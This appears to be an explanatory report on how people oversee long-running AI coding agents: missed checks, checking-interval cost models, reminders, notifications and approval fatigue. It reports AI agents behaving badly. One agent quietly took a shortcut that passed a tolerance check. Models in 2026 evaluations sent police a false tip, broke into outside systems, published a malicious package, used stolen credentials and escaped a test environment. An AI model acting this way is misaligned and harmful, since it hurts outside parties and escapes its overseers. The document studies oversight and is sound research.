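*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team gives agents ordinary research tasks to see whether they do them properly. These scientists also prefer to examine the results and records of each run after it ends, rather than watch the agents continuously.

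In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. Someone who came back and checked only the answer would have missed it.

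The laboratory provides little evidence about forgetting, because reviewing agents is the team's job and the records remain available until someone reads them. Passi also worked on the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

### Questions that nobody answers

People would have less to remember if agents stopped and asked for help whenever they needed it. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reasons were:

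| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or add technical context | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
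| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request, the kind of question that would have saved the customer records. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The most common reason people interrupted the agent suggests that they often had to supply something it hadn't asked for.

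Even a well-timed question from an agent helps only if somebody sees it. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once, most commonly three. Many shared their screens and walked the researchers through a real project. The developers checked on their agents by watching for spinners to stop or turning their heads from one window to the next, and they sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had noticed.

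The developers most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. "When I come across [an]other session it's stuck there," one said. Another missed alerts when absorbed in a single agent's work. Ten of the 14 had arranged their screens to show every agent at a glance, while the other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch between them. Developers in both groups often missed an update when they turned away from an agent even briefly. A question in a covered window can't serve as a reminder until the developer happens to look, as with the washing-machine light in the household experiment by Loft and colleagues.

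Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan parallel work, keeps a log of each agent and shows all of them on one dashboard. An agent that needs attention turns yellow and blinks. Sixteen developers worked on sets of small programming jobs with and without the tool. With it, they completed jobs at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from noticing stuck agents sooner.

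Nobody has published how long agents' questions usually wait for an answer. Anthropic's measure of a turn ends when Claude Code asks a question, so it leaves out the delay before the person returns. If the agent the developer launched at 4 pm asks her at 4:20 which of two addresses is current, and she answers at 6, the log will show a 20-minute turn.

### Do experienced users watch well, or drift away?

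People grant agents more freedom as they get used to them. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but do it by watching for moments when they need to step in instead of approving each step.

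That reading is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also start longer turns, which leave more time for an interruption. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, turns 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. In the newer data, each instruction set off about 12 actions for experts and about five for novices, although Anthropic rated expertise by how well people understood the task, not how long they had used the tool. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start than those who gave up earlier.

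The rate also covers only the turns that somebody interrupted. At 9%, that leaves 91 turns in 100, and the log doesn't record whether anyone was watching them. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so many of the people who interrupted had probably never looked away. Interrupting an agent they were already watching doesn't show that they would remember to check on one an hour later.

OpenAI's figures seem more relevant to long runs. In the six months before its report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. But the agent may have finished those tasks far sooner, and some interventions may have been answers to the agent's questions rather than the result of a check. The figure also leaves out any task that failed because nobody came back in time.

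There is better evidence that people choose sensibly which agents to watch. Most people surveyed by Salerno and colleagues pay more attention when more is at stake. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If staff had been neglecting their agents, results should have gotten worse. But the models also improved over those months, and Anthropic had Claude judge whether each session had succeeded, so some failures may have gone unnoticed.

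However, Anthropic also found that among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless, since approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. But it does mean that oversight of complex work depends more on people choosing and remembering to look.

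Experience with agents doesn't necessarily help people spot mistakes either. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who used agents a lot were no better at finding hidden errors than people who used them less. Skill in Python made more difference, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden error, but often they only reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to look over its own work.

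Their attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a task that went well came in between. The second figure comes from six people and may be partly chance, but it matches Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews. One person who had seen an agent do well decided to "offload this" and let it carry on. Another said that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

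These findings don't really conflict, because choosing which agent to watch and returning to it are different tasks. A developer may judge correctly that the customer records need a check and the unit tests don't, then turn to something else and come back to the records too late. There is reasonable evidence that people judge well which agents to check, but almost none that they return when they meant to. The little evidence about when they return, mainly from Long and colleagues and one person Pu and colleagues interviewed, suggests that they are often late, but it comes from too few people to show how common lateness is.

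### Nobody has measured forgetting

None of these studies measured forgetting separately from choosing not to look. To count a check as forgotten, researchers need to know that a person meant to look, roughly when, and that they didn't remember in time. The company logs don't record what users intended. Pu and colleagues could see when participants left the agent's tab and how long they stayed away, but didn't ask them when they planned to return. Salerno and colleagues report which strategies people use and what makes them more or less careful, but those findings don't cover someone who meant to look at 5 o'clock and remembered at 6.

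The developers who found an agent stuck on a question are the closest example of people forgetting to check. Some had probably meant to look sooner and forgot. Others may not have planned to look until they finished what they were doing, in which case they were late but hadn't forgotten anything. One developer in the same study couldn't remember what they had told an agent to do, but someone can forget the task and still check on time.

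In session logs, forgetting a session can look the same as giving up on it. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and the agent wrote no code. By this measure, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic takes this to mean that novices are more likely to give up. Most of the novices who abandoned sessions probably did give up, but someone who stepped away after an error message and forgot the session would leave the same record.

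Interviews can't fill the gap by themselves because, like diaries of slips, they capture only the lapses that people noticed. Dissanayake and colleagues asked people whether they noticed when they were being careless with an AI's work. Some knew and had decided that the task didn't deserve more effort, but another said that the carelessness could go unnoticed in very busy periods. The distinction between deliberate and unnoticed carelessness is the right one, but they asked about how carefully people evaluated results, not whether they came back.

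### A study that would count missed checks

Researchers could measure forgetting by recording when people intend to check and comparing those times with when they actually do. The participants would be people who already use agents for their own work, and the study would cover only runs that they expect to last at least half an hour. It could work like this:

1. When someone launches an agent, the software asks when they next plan to look at it. The answers include "when it finishes" and "I have no plan to".
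2. The software records each time the person opens the agent's window and each message the agent sends.
3. A single key lets people record that they have thought of the agent and decided to leave it alone. The badge button in the office study by Sellen and colleagues served a similar purpose.
4. If the planned time passes without a look, the software says nothing until the person next opens the agent or the day ends. It then asks what happened. An earlier question would act as a reminder.

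Allowing 15 minutes either side of the planned time, the researchers could sort the results as follows:

| What the software recorded | What the person says afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A look within the 15 minutes | Nothing needed | Check made |
| A press of the "leave it" key, and no later plan | Nothing needed | Decision not to look |
| Neither | "I thought of it but was busy" | Decision, or no opportunity |
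| Neither | "It didn't cross my mind until later" | Missed check |
| A look, with an error already visible | "I saw nothing wrong" | Looked without noticing |

The second and fourth rows would look the same in an ordinary log. If someone presses the key but intends to look ten minutes later, the software should also ask for the new time. The last row requires someone to inspect the agent's work afterwards and find out when the error first appeared.

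The main difficulty is that stating a plan probably makes people more likely to keep it, much as a diary may have helped the people who had to make a telephone call a week later. To measure this effect, the researchers could ask for a plan on only a random half of launches. If people looked at the agent sooner or more often on those launches, asking for a plan was helping, and the measured rate of missed checks would be too low. Some people will also say they were busy when they had forgotten, because it sounds better. The key press reduces this problem because it records the decision when the person makes it.

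A study of 100 people, each planning 20 checks, could be enough. Suppose people miss one planned check in five, and the researchers want to know the rate to within three percentage points either way. They would need about 680 planned checks if each were independent of the others. But some people are more forgetful than others, so 20 checks by one person are less informative than one check by each of 20 people. If differences between people account for a tenth of the variation, the researchers would need about 2,000 planned checks. Someone who plans one check each working day would reach 20 in four weeks, or in about eight if the software asks on only half of launches.

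Companies could get a partial answer sooner by using their logs to publish how long agents' questions wait for a reply and how that wait changes with the length of the run. A long wait wouldn't prove that anyone forgot. But if people answered nearly all questions within a few minutes, even after an agent had been silent for an hour, forgetting would be a minor problem for agents that ask questions. It could still be a serious problem for agents that misunderstand their instructions and carry on without asking.

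## How often should someone check, and what does a missed check cost?

Although nobody has measured how often people forget to check on their agents, we can estimate the harm it would do. Suppose the developer runs an agent that answers customers' emails around the clock. Now and then it starts promising refunds by mistake and continues until she checks. She will get little else done if she checks every five minutes, but the refunds will pile up if she checks only once a month.

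### The best interval between checks

A small model of her problem needs four quantities. The values here are illustrative, since no study has measured them for agents.

- λ is the number of faults that arise per hour. At 0.05, the agent goes wrong about once every 20 hours.
- k is the harm a fault does in each hour that it goes unnoticed, here $40.
- c is the cost of a check, here $4, or five minutes of her time at $48 an hour.
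- T is the number of hours between checks.

A fault can arise at any point between two checks, so on average it has been running for half the interval, T/2, when she finds it. Her cost per hour is therefore about

c/T + λkT/2

where c/T pays for her time and λkT/2 is the expected harm.

| Time between checks | Checking, per hour | Expected harm, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $8.00 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
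| 1 hour | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 hours | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 hours | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 8 hours | $0.50 | $8.00 | $8.50 |

The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at T = √(2c/(λk)). With these values, T is 2 hours, and the average fault runs for one hour before she finds it.

She doesn't need to find the exact interval, because checking twice or half as often as is ideal adds only 25% to the cost. She can also misjudge how often the agent fails. If faults arise four times as often as she thinks, she ought to check every hour, but checking every two hours adds only 25% to the cost. For people who have no idea how likely a failure is, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule that minimizes the worst-case cost.

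Maintenance engineers use the same formula for equipment that can fail unnoticed. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a standby generator, which may have been broken for weeks when the power goes out. The formula is an approximation that works when faults are rare compared with checks. With the developer's numbers and no repair costs, the chapter's exact equations give a best interval of 1 hour 58 minutes to minimise the cost per fault, or 2 hours 4 minutes to minimise the cost per hour.

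Computer operators had a similar problem in the 1970s. A long job could crash, so they saved its progress at "checkpoints" and restarted from the latest one. Saving too often wasted computer time, while saving too rarely meant repeating a lot of work after a crash. Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that the best interval is about √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). This is the developer's formula with every loss measured in time. For a computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 15 hours, the best interval was 21 minutes.

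Young assumed that operators noticed a crash almost as soon as it happened. A silent fault can go unnoticed for longer, so the latest checkpoint may already contain the damage. If the 4 pm developer's agent deletes customers from the file at 4:10 and she saves a copy at 4:30, the copy will be missing them too.

The model also applies to the original 4 pm job, which finishes by itself at 6. If she reviews it only then, a fault will have run for an hour on average, and the expected harm is $4. Checking at 5 as well would halve that, saving $2, but would cost $4. The extra check is worthwhile only if a fault does more than $80 of harm an hour. This supports the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who preferred to review finished work, at least when mistakes do little harm. The argument for waiting is weaker for her own job, because the harm jumps when the agent starts building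 reports on the wrong records.

### How well people choose an interval

Engineers who study supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automatic process and steps in when necessary, have compared how often people check with how often they should. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly drifting signal, with a penalty for each look at the signal and for each prediction error. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when a long interval was the best choice.

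That is the opposite of neglect, but participants had nothing to do except sample the signal. In Laera and colleagues' experiment, people had other work to do, and they looked at the clock half as often once each look lost them points. A developer may similarly check too often while thinking about her agent and not at all once she is absorbed in something else.

A good supervisor would also adjust the interval to what the agent is likely to do next. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, cites the view that operators need to know the state of a system mainly to predict what it will do next. If the developer sees at 3 pm that her agent is about to start on a large batch of refund requests, she should look again soon. If its inbox is empty, she can wait longer.

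### Two ways of forgetting

So far the developer has made every check. Now let her miss each one with probability m, regardless of whether she made the last. A fault still waits T/2 on average for the next planned check, and on average she misses m/(1−m) checks before she makes one. Each miss adds T hours, so the average delay becomes

T/2 + Tm/(1−m) = T(1+m)/(2(1−m))

The telephone studies suggest that m is roughly 0.3 for a check with a narrow window. At that value, the delay rises from 1 hour to about 1.86 hours. She can make up for much of this by planning more frequent checks. If she plans one every 1 hour 14 minutes, her total cost is $4.56 an hour, compared with $4 if she never forgot.

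This kind of forgetting is mild because she gets another chance to check every two hours. A fault would run for 16 hours only if she missed eight checks in a row, which would happen with about one fault in 15,000.

But real lapses probably come in runs. If the developer has gone home, whatever made her forget the agent at 5 will probably make her forget it at 7 and 9 too. Suppose instead that she finds 90% of faults at the next planned check, after an hour on average. In the other 10% of cases, she forgets to check until the next morning, and the fault runs for 16 hours. The average delay is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 hours.

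| What happens to the checks | Average time a fault runs | Expected harm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| She makes every check | 1 hour | $2.00 |
| She misses 30%, independently | 1.86 hours | $3.71 |
| One fault in ten runs until morning | 2.5 hours | $5.00 |
| The same, but the agent stops after 4 hours without a check | At most 1.3 hours | At most $2.60 |

She does worse with one long lapse in ten than with three short ones. The long lapses account for 1.6 of the 2.5 hours, so a tenth of the faults cause almost two-thirds of the harm. If harm grew with the square of the time instead of in proportion to it, perhaps because customers told each other about the refunds, that tenth would cause over 95% of the harm.

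The average delay is even longer if one planned check in ten, rather than one fault in ten, leads to a lapse of this length. An interval with a lapse lasts 18 hours, including the two hours before the missed check. The nine ordinary intervals also total 18 hours, so an agent that runs day and night would spend half its time in these longer intervals. Half of its faults would occur then and wait nine hours on average for a check, which raises the overall average delay to five hours.

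An automatic stop works well against long lapses. If the agent stops after four hours without a check, no fault can run longer than that, and the average falls to at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 hours. To get the same result by remembering better, the developer would have to cut her long lapses from one in 10 to one in 50. But the stop also halts agents that were working properly, and the model doesn't account for this.

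### How many agents one person can check

Checking one agent for five minutes every two hours takes very little time, but checking 24 agents at the same rate takes all 120 minutes.

Researchers who study how many robots one person can manage use nearly the same calculation and call the result "fan-out". They divide the time a robot can go without attention by the time each intervention takes, then add one. If an agent can go 115 minutes without attention and each check takes five minutes, the fan-out is 115/5 + 1, which is also 24.

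The practical limit is lower. If each agent has a fault every 20 hours, 24 agents produce more than one fault an hour. If each fix takes 20 minutes, the developer can manage only 17 agents. If each check takes 15 minutes, because she needs time to get back into her own work, she can check only eight, even without fixing anything. If she wants to spend no more than an eighth of her day on five-minute checks, she can have three. Three was also the most common number among the developers Long and colleagues interviewed, though they may have settled on it for other reasons.

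Moray points out that the parts of a factory or power station affect one another, so an operator who reads one instrument learns something about what the others will show. But a developer who sees that one agent is answering emails correctly learns nothing about another that is rebuilding a database. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) accordingly treats oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas older software mainly needed commands.

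Forgetting a round of checks also does more harm when there are more agents. If the developer checks them all in one round, she has only one thing to remember, which should help. But if she forgets the evening round, all of them go unattended. At the model's fault rate, about 13 of 24 agents would have gone wrong at least once in the 16 hours before she came back.

### Uneven faults and imperfect checks

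The model assumes that faults are equally likely at any time, but an agent that misreads its instructions often does so at the start. For uneven risk, *Inspection Policies* sets the frequency of checks in proportion to the square root of the failure rate. If an agent is four times as likely to go wrong in its first half-hour, the developer would check twice as often then. For machinery that wears out, the same reasoning puts checks closer together over time. In one of the chapter's examples, the first check comes after about 206 units of time, the second 102 later and the third 85 after that.

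Faults may also cluster. Young treated computer failures as random but admitted that in practice they bunch, because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". A developer who has just corrected an agent should therefore check it again sooner than usual.

The assumption that every check finds the fault is more doubtful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people left about 60% of the hidden errors in place. If each check on an agent independently missed a fault 60% of the time, the average delay would be 4 hours for someone who never forgot to check and about 6.1 hours for someone who forgot 30% of the time. Perfect memory would save about two hours, but the delay would still be four times what the simple model predicts. Repeated checks are probably not independent either, since a summary that hides the problem at 5 o'clock is likely to hide it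 at 7.

*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out the best schedule for tests that can miss a failure, but the calculation requires an estimate of how often they miss. AI monitors could check far more often than a person, though they also miss a lot. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models the records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The best score for identifying the decision the user objected to was 0.52 out of 1. Newer models may do better, but a developer who relies on such a monitor can't assume that nothing is wrong just because it hasn't raised an alert.

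Sometimes a fault causes visible symptoms before anyone checks. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers systems whose symptoms appear some time after they fail. An inspection is then worthwhile only if it is likely to happen before the symptoms appear. A customer's complaint about a refund would be such a symptom. If complaints usually arrive within an hour, the developer gains little from checking every two hours.

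### Faults that went unnoticed for months

Several incidents from 2026, all involving Anthropic's Claude models in automated tests, show how long a fault can last when nobody checks.

| What the agent did | When | When someone found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | Police learned of it on 7 October | 81 days |
| Broke into the systems of three organisations | April at the earliest | Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
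| Broke into other outside systems | January | Anthropic found the incident in August | At least six months |

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions ruled out several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

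The break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the error. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

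Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that anyone had planned to check these runs and forgot. The incidents are still useful because they separate the time it takes to find a fault from the time before anyone looks for it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs two days later and found the three incidents the day after that, so a fault that had lasted since April took about a day to find once the review began.

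That review missed the January incident because, as Anthropic explained in September, the search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine. The wider search found no further cases as serious as these.

### Harm that doesn't wait

The same incidents show that the length of a delay is a poor measure of harm. At $40 an hour, an 81-day delay would cost nearly $78,000, but the police website had marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this case and similar ones as minimal. The tip did no more harm in October than it had in July, so k was close to zero.

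In one of the break-ins, by contrast, most of the damage happened quickly. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and Claude had used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. Someone who checked every two hours would have had only an even chance of checking while the package was online. Checking earlier in the run might still have helped, because the runs in these break-ins involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and Claude spent part of that time trying to get the email address it needed to open a PyPI account.

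The model fails when a fault does all its harm at once and nobody can undo it. If that harm is H, the expected cost per hour is c/T + λH. The interval T no longer affects the harm, so the expected cost is lowest if nobody ever checks. That is bad advice when the agent's next fault might be slower, but a check can't prevent harm that has already happened. If the 4 pm developer has no backup, even an on-time check at 5 can't recover the deleted customer records.

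## Which reminders bring people back?

When a fault does harm gradually, as the mistaken refunds do, the developer saves money by looking sooner. A reminder is the cheapest way to get her to look. She can set one herself before she turns to other work, or the agent can send her one while it runs. The reminder has to reach her when she can act, and she has to keep taking reminders seriously after the first hundred.

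### Plans that name the moment

The simplest method, which needs no device, is to make a plan in the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X", which psychologists call an "implementation intention". For example, the developer decides at 4 pm, "When the meeting ends, I will open the agent's log," instead of telling herself to look at the agent later. This turns a time-based intention into an event-based one and settles what she will do first.

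A meta-analysis of 36 comparisons, *The effect of implementation intention on prospective memory* (2015), found that such plans improved prospective memory in healthy young adults by 0.445 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about two in three people with a plan would do better than the average person without one. The gain is worthwhile because a plan takes only a few seconds to make, but many people with a plan will still forget.

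If-then plans seem to help most when nothing else would prompt the person. *Implementation Intentions and Facilitation of Prospective Memory* reports an experiment in which older adults had to write the day of the week on every sheet of paper they received. Those who formed an if-then plan were more than twice as likely to do so as those who only heard the instruction or rehearsed it. The plan made no difference on another task, where the cues stood out. A developer would therefore gain more from a plan for checking an agent that works silently than one whose questions pop up on her screen.

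*The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* (Koo, Neumann and colleagues, 2022) found no statistically significant overall benefit from the technique in 48 older and 59 younger adults. If about half of the participants served as a comparison group, a study of this size would detect the meta-analysis's average effect only about 60% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against the technique. The study also found no significant benefit on new tasks after the single training session, so the developer would probably have to make a fresh plan each time she launches an agent.

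She also has to choose the situation well. The end of a meeting is a poor choice, because if the meeting lasts until 6:15, the check has to wait until then. People in the diary study of everyday intentions often never came across the cue they had picked. Something she is bound to do herself, such as unplugging her laptop from the projector, is safer. According to Dismukes, people also remember better when they meet the cue in the context they had in mind when they made the plan. For example, a message for a colleague is easier to remember at work than in a grocery store. So at 4 pm the developer should picture the meeting room and the projector cable.

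None of this gets her to look at 5 if she is still presenting. For that she needs something that makes a noise.

### Alarms, notes and what happens without them

External reminders can work very well. In Kvavilashvili and Fisher's telephone studies, nobody who was prompted by a text message forgot to call. Even Dismukes, who studies forgetting, keeps a writing pad on the desk that lists more than two dozen things to remember.

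The psychologist Sam Gilbert studies when people set reminders and what they lose by relying on them. In his laboratory task, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for a few special circles that belong at another edge. They can try to remember the exceptions, or they can set a reminder by moving each special circle next to its edge at the start, so that its position prompts them when its turn comes.

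Reminders improve people's scores on memory tests, and people tend to overuse them. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2020, participants could earn full points by relying on memory or fewer points by using reminders. They chose reminders more often than would have maximised their score, partly because they underestimated their own memories. They knew they were taking a memory test, which may explain why they doubted their memories when the parents weren't concerned about ever forgetting a child. At 4 pm the developer is thinking about customer records, and it may not occur to her that she could forget them.

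Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert then gave 158 volunteers a version of the task in which some circles were worth ten times as much as others. People mostly set reminders for the valuable circles, and they remembered more of both kinds, presumably because they had less to keep in mind. When the researchers took the reminders away, people remembered the low-value circles better than the valuable ones, because they had relied on the reminders for the valuable ones instead of keeping them in memory.

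A developer who expects a message from her agent is probably relying on it to remind her to check. If the message doesn't arrive, she may be worse off than if she had never counted on it.

The content of a reminder also matters. Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein showed in 1998 that a reminder works best when it names both the cue and the action. Reminding people only of the cue they were waiting for worked no better than giving them no reminder. By this standard, a calendar alert that reads "5 pm" is close to useless. The developer can write "5 pm: open the customer file and count the rows", which includes both parts, in ten seconds while she still has the job in mind.

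The developer should also set the alarm for a time when she can act on it. In Dodhia and Dismukes's experiment, a message at the end of an interruption helped far more than a reminder at the start. If the alarm goes off while she is answering a question, she will probably silence it and may then forget. A second alarm ten minutes later would remind her again and takes almost no effort to set.

### An alert for the back seat

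Carmakers have spent a decade building reminders for a far more serious lapse. General Motors introduced one of the first rear-seat alerts in 2016. The system has no means of sensing a child, so it works from the doors:

1. The driver opens and closes a rear door up to ten minutes before starting the car, or while the car is running.
2. The system stores the fact that someone or something may be on the back seat.
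3. When the driver switches off the engine, the car chimes and displays a message to look in the rear seat.

This catches the typical case, in which a parent straps in a child, drives past the day care and parks at work. But it also goes off for a bag of shopping, and it can miss a child if the driver stops on the way. If the driver stops for fuel without opening a rear door, the alert sounds at the pump but not at the office, because no rear door has opened since the engine restarted. The father in the 2019 case who parked at home for two and a half hours and then drove on would have heard the alert only at the first stops. A door-based system also doesn't help a child who climbs into a parked car, which is how about a quarter of the children who died in hot cars got in.

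Other systems detect the child, using ultrasonic sensors that respond to movement or radar sensitive enough to pick up a sleeping baby's breathing, even under a blanket. These systems can avoid alerting the driver when only shopping is left in the car. They can also keep working after the driver has walked away, so the car can sound its horn or send a message to a phone. The driver then gets the reminder while the child is in danger, not just when switching off the engine, preoccupied and already reaching for the door.

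Lawmakers and carmakers have mostly accepted less than this. The US infrastructure law of 2021 gave the Department of Transportation two years to require that new passenger cars alert drivers to check the back seat, but the department had issued no rule by the November 2023 deadline. A door-based system would be enough to satisfy the law. It would also satisfy the promise 20 carmakers made in 2019 to make alerts standard by the 2025 model year.

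Since November 2019, Italy has required anyone driving a child under four to use a seat alarm, which may be built into the seat or the car, or be a separate device. The rule applies to old cars as well as new ones. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, began awarding points for child detection in 2023, and since 2025 it has given them only to systems that sense the child directly.

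American death counts don't yet show that alerts have saved lives. Null's count for 2025 was close to the long-run average. It was well below the peak of 2018 and 2019, but the count had already fallen further by 2021, when few cars on the road had an alert. Any effect would be hard to see. About 20 of the deaths each year involve a forgotten child. If a fifth of those children were in cars with alerts that always worked, the alerts would save four of them, but the total count varies by much more than that from year to year. Cars also stay in use so long that a new feature takes many years to reach most families.

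Drivers will also hear the alert far more often than they need it. If it sounds after every trip with a child, the rough estimate from surveys of parents implies at least 14,000 needless alerts for each one that matters, not counting those set off by shopping. Developers likewise get far more messages from agents than they need.

### What coding agents announce

Unlike a door sensor, an agent can describe what it is doing. Its maker decides which events produce a message. Anthropic lists the ones for Claude Code in its documentation, and the conditions matter as much as the events:

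| What happens | When the user of a terminal session gets a notification |
|---|---|
| The agent wants permission for an action | After about six seconds without typing |
| The agent finishes responding | About 60 seconds later, if the user hasn't typed and no background helper is still running |
| A session in the background needs an answer | When it starts waiting, but only if the user has the "agent view" screen open |
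| A session in the background finishes or fails | Only if the user has agent view open |
| A usage limit ends while the computer has been asleep for more than about half an hour | When Claude Code finds that it needs the user to press Enter before it continues |
| The agent has been working for an hour | Never |
| The agent has misread its instructions | Never |

The delays are sensible, since a person who is still typing doesn't need an alert. The requirement to keep agent view open is more awkward. A developer who closes that screen before a meeting won't be notified if a background agent fails, so she can rely on the notice only if she remembers to leave the screen open.

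OpenAI's Codex offers something similar. *Codex CLI Agent Notifications* (2026) describes alerts that appear if a turn finishes or Codex requests approval while the user is looking at another window. In the desktop version, users can choose when to be notified that a turn is complete, according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*.

Desktop alerts don't help a developer whose laptop is in another room. Claude Code can also send messages to a phone, as Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* explains. Claude decides when to send one, typically when a long task finishes or when it needs a decision. Users can turn these messages on or off, but they can't choose which events trigger them. Focus mode on an iPhone or battery saving on an Android phone can delay or suppress the message. People tend to turn on Focus for meetings, so the developer may not get the reminder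 when she most needs it.

An alert set up by hand can also fail silently. Anthropic gives a short command that makes a Mac display a notification whenever Claude Code needs input. The command goes through a built-in program called Script Editor, and if that program lacks permission to show notifications, neither the notification nor a warning appears. Testing the alert once will reveal the problem, but a developer who skips the test will go to her meeting relying on a reminder that won't appear, much like Gilbert's volunteers after the researchers had removed their reminders.

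The last two rows of the table are the larger problem. Nothing on Anthropic's list would alert the 4 pm developer that her agent has deleted the wrong customers. She can partly solve this herself, because users can ask for a phone message in their instructions, such as "notify me when the tests finish". She could write, "Notify me when the customer file is clean, with the number of customers deleted, before you start the reports." Then she doesn't have to remember the agent at 5, and the message will come at about the right moment even if the clean-up takes 40 minutes instead of an hour. This works only if the agent follows the instruction and her phone lets the message through.

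Claude Code can also run one of her scripts whenever a particular file changes, whichever program changed it, so the alert doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. But she asked the agent to change the customer file, so an alert that it has changed will look the same whether the agent corrected some postcodes or deleted 400 customer records. To distinguish these, the script would have to count the rows, and she would have to plan for that beforehand.

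### Requests that people stop reading

More messages would mean fewer gaps, but people stop reading messages that are nearly always routine. The best evidence comes from permission requests, in which Claude Code stops and asks before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have seen many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests at the time. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

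A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 98 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 98% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they do read some things. That comparison is only suggestive, because users often reject a plan to get a better one, while a command to run the tests leaves little to improve.

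In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

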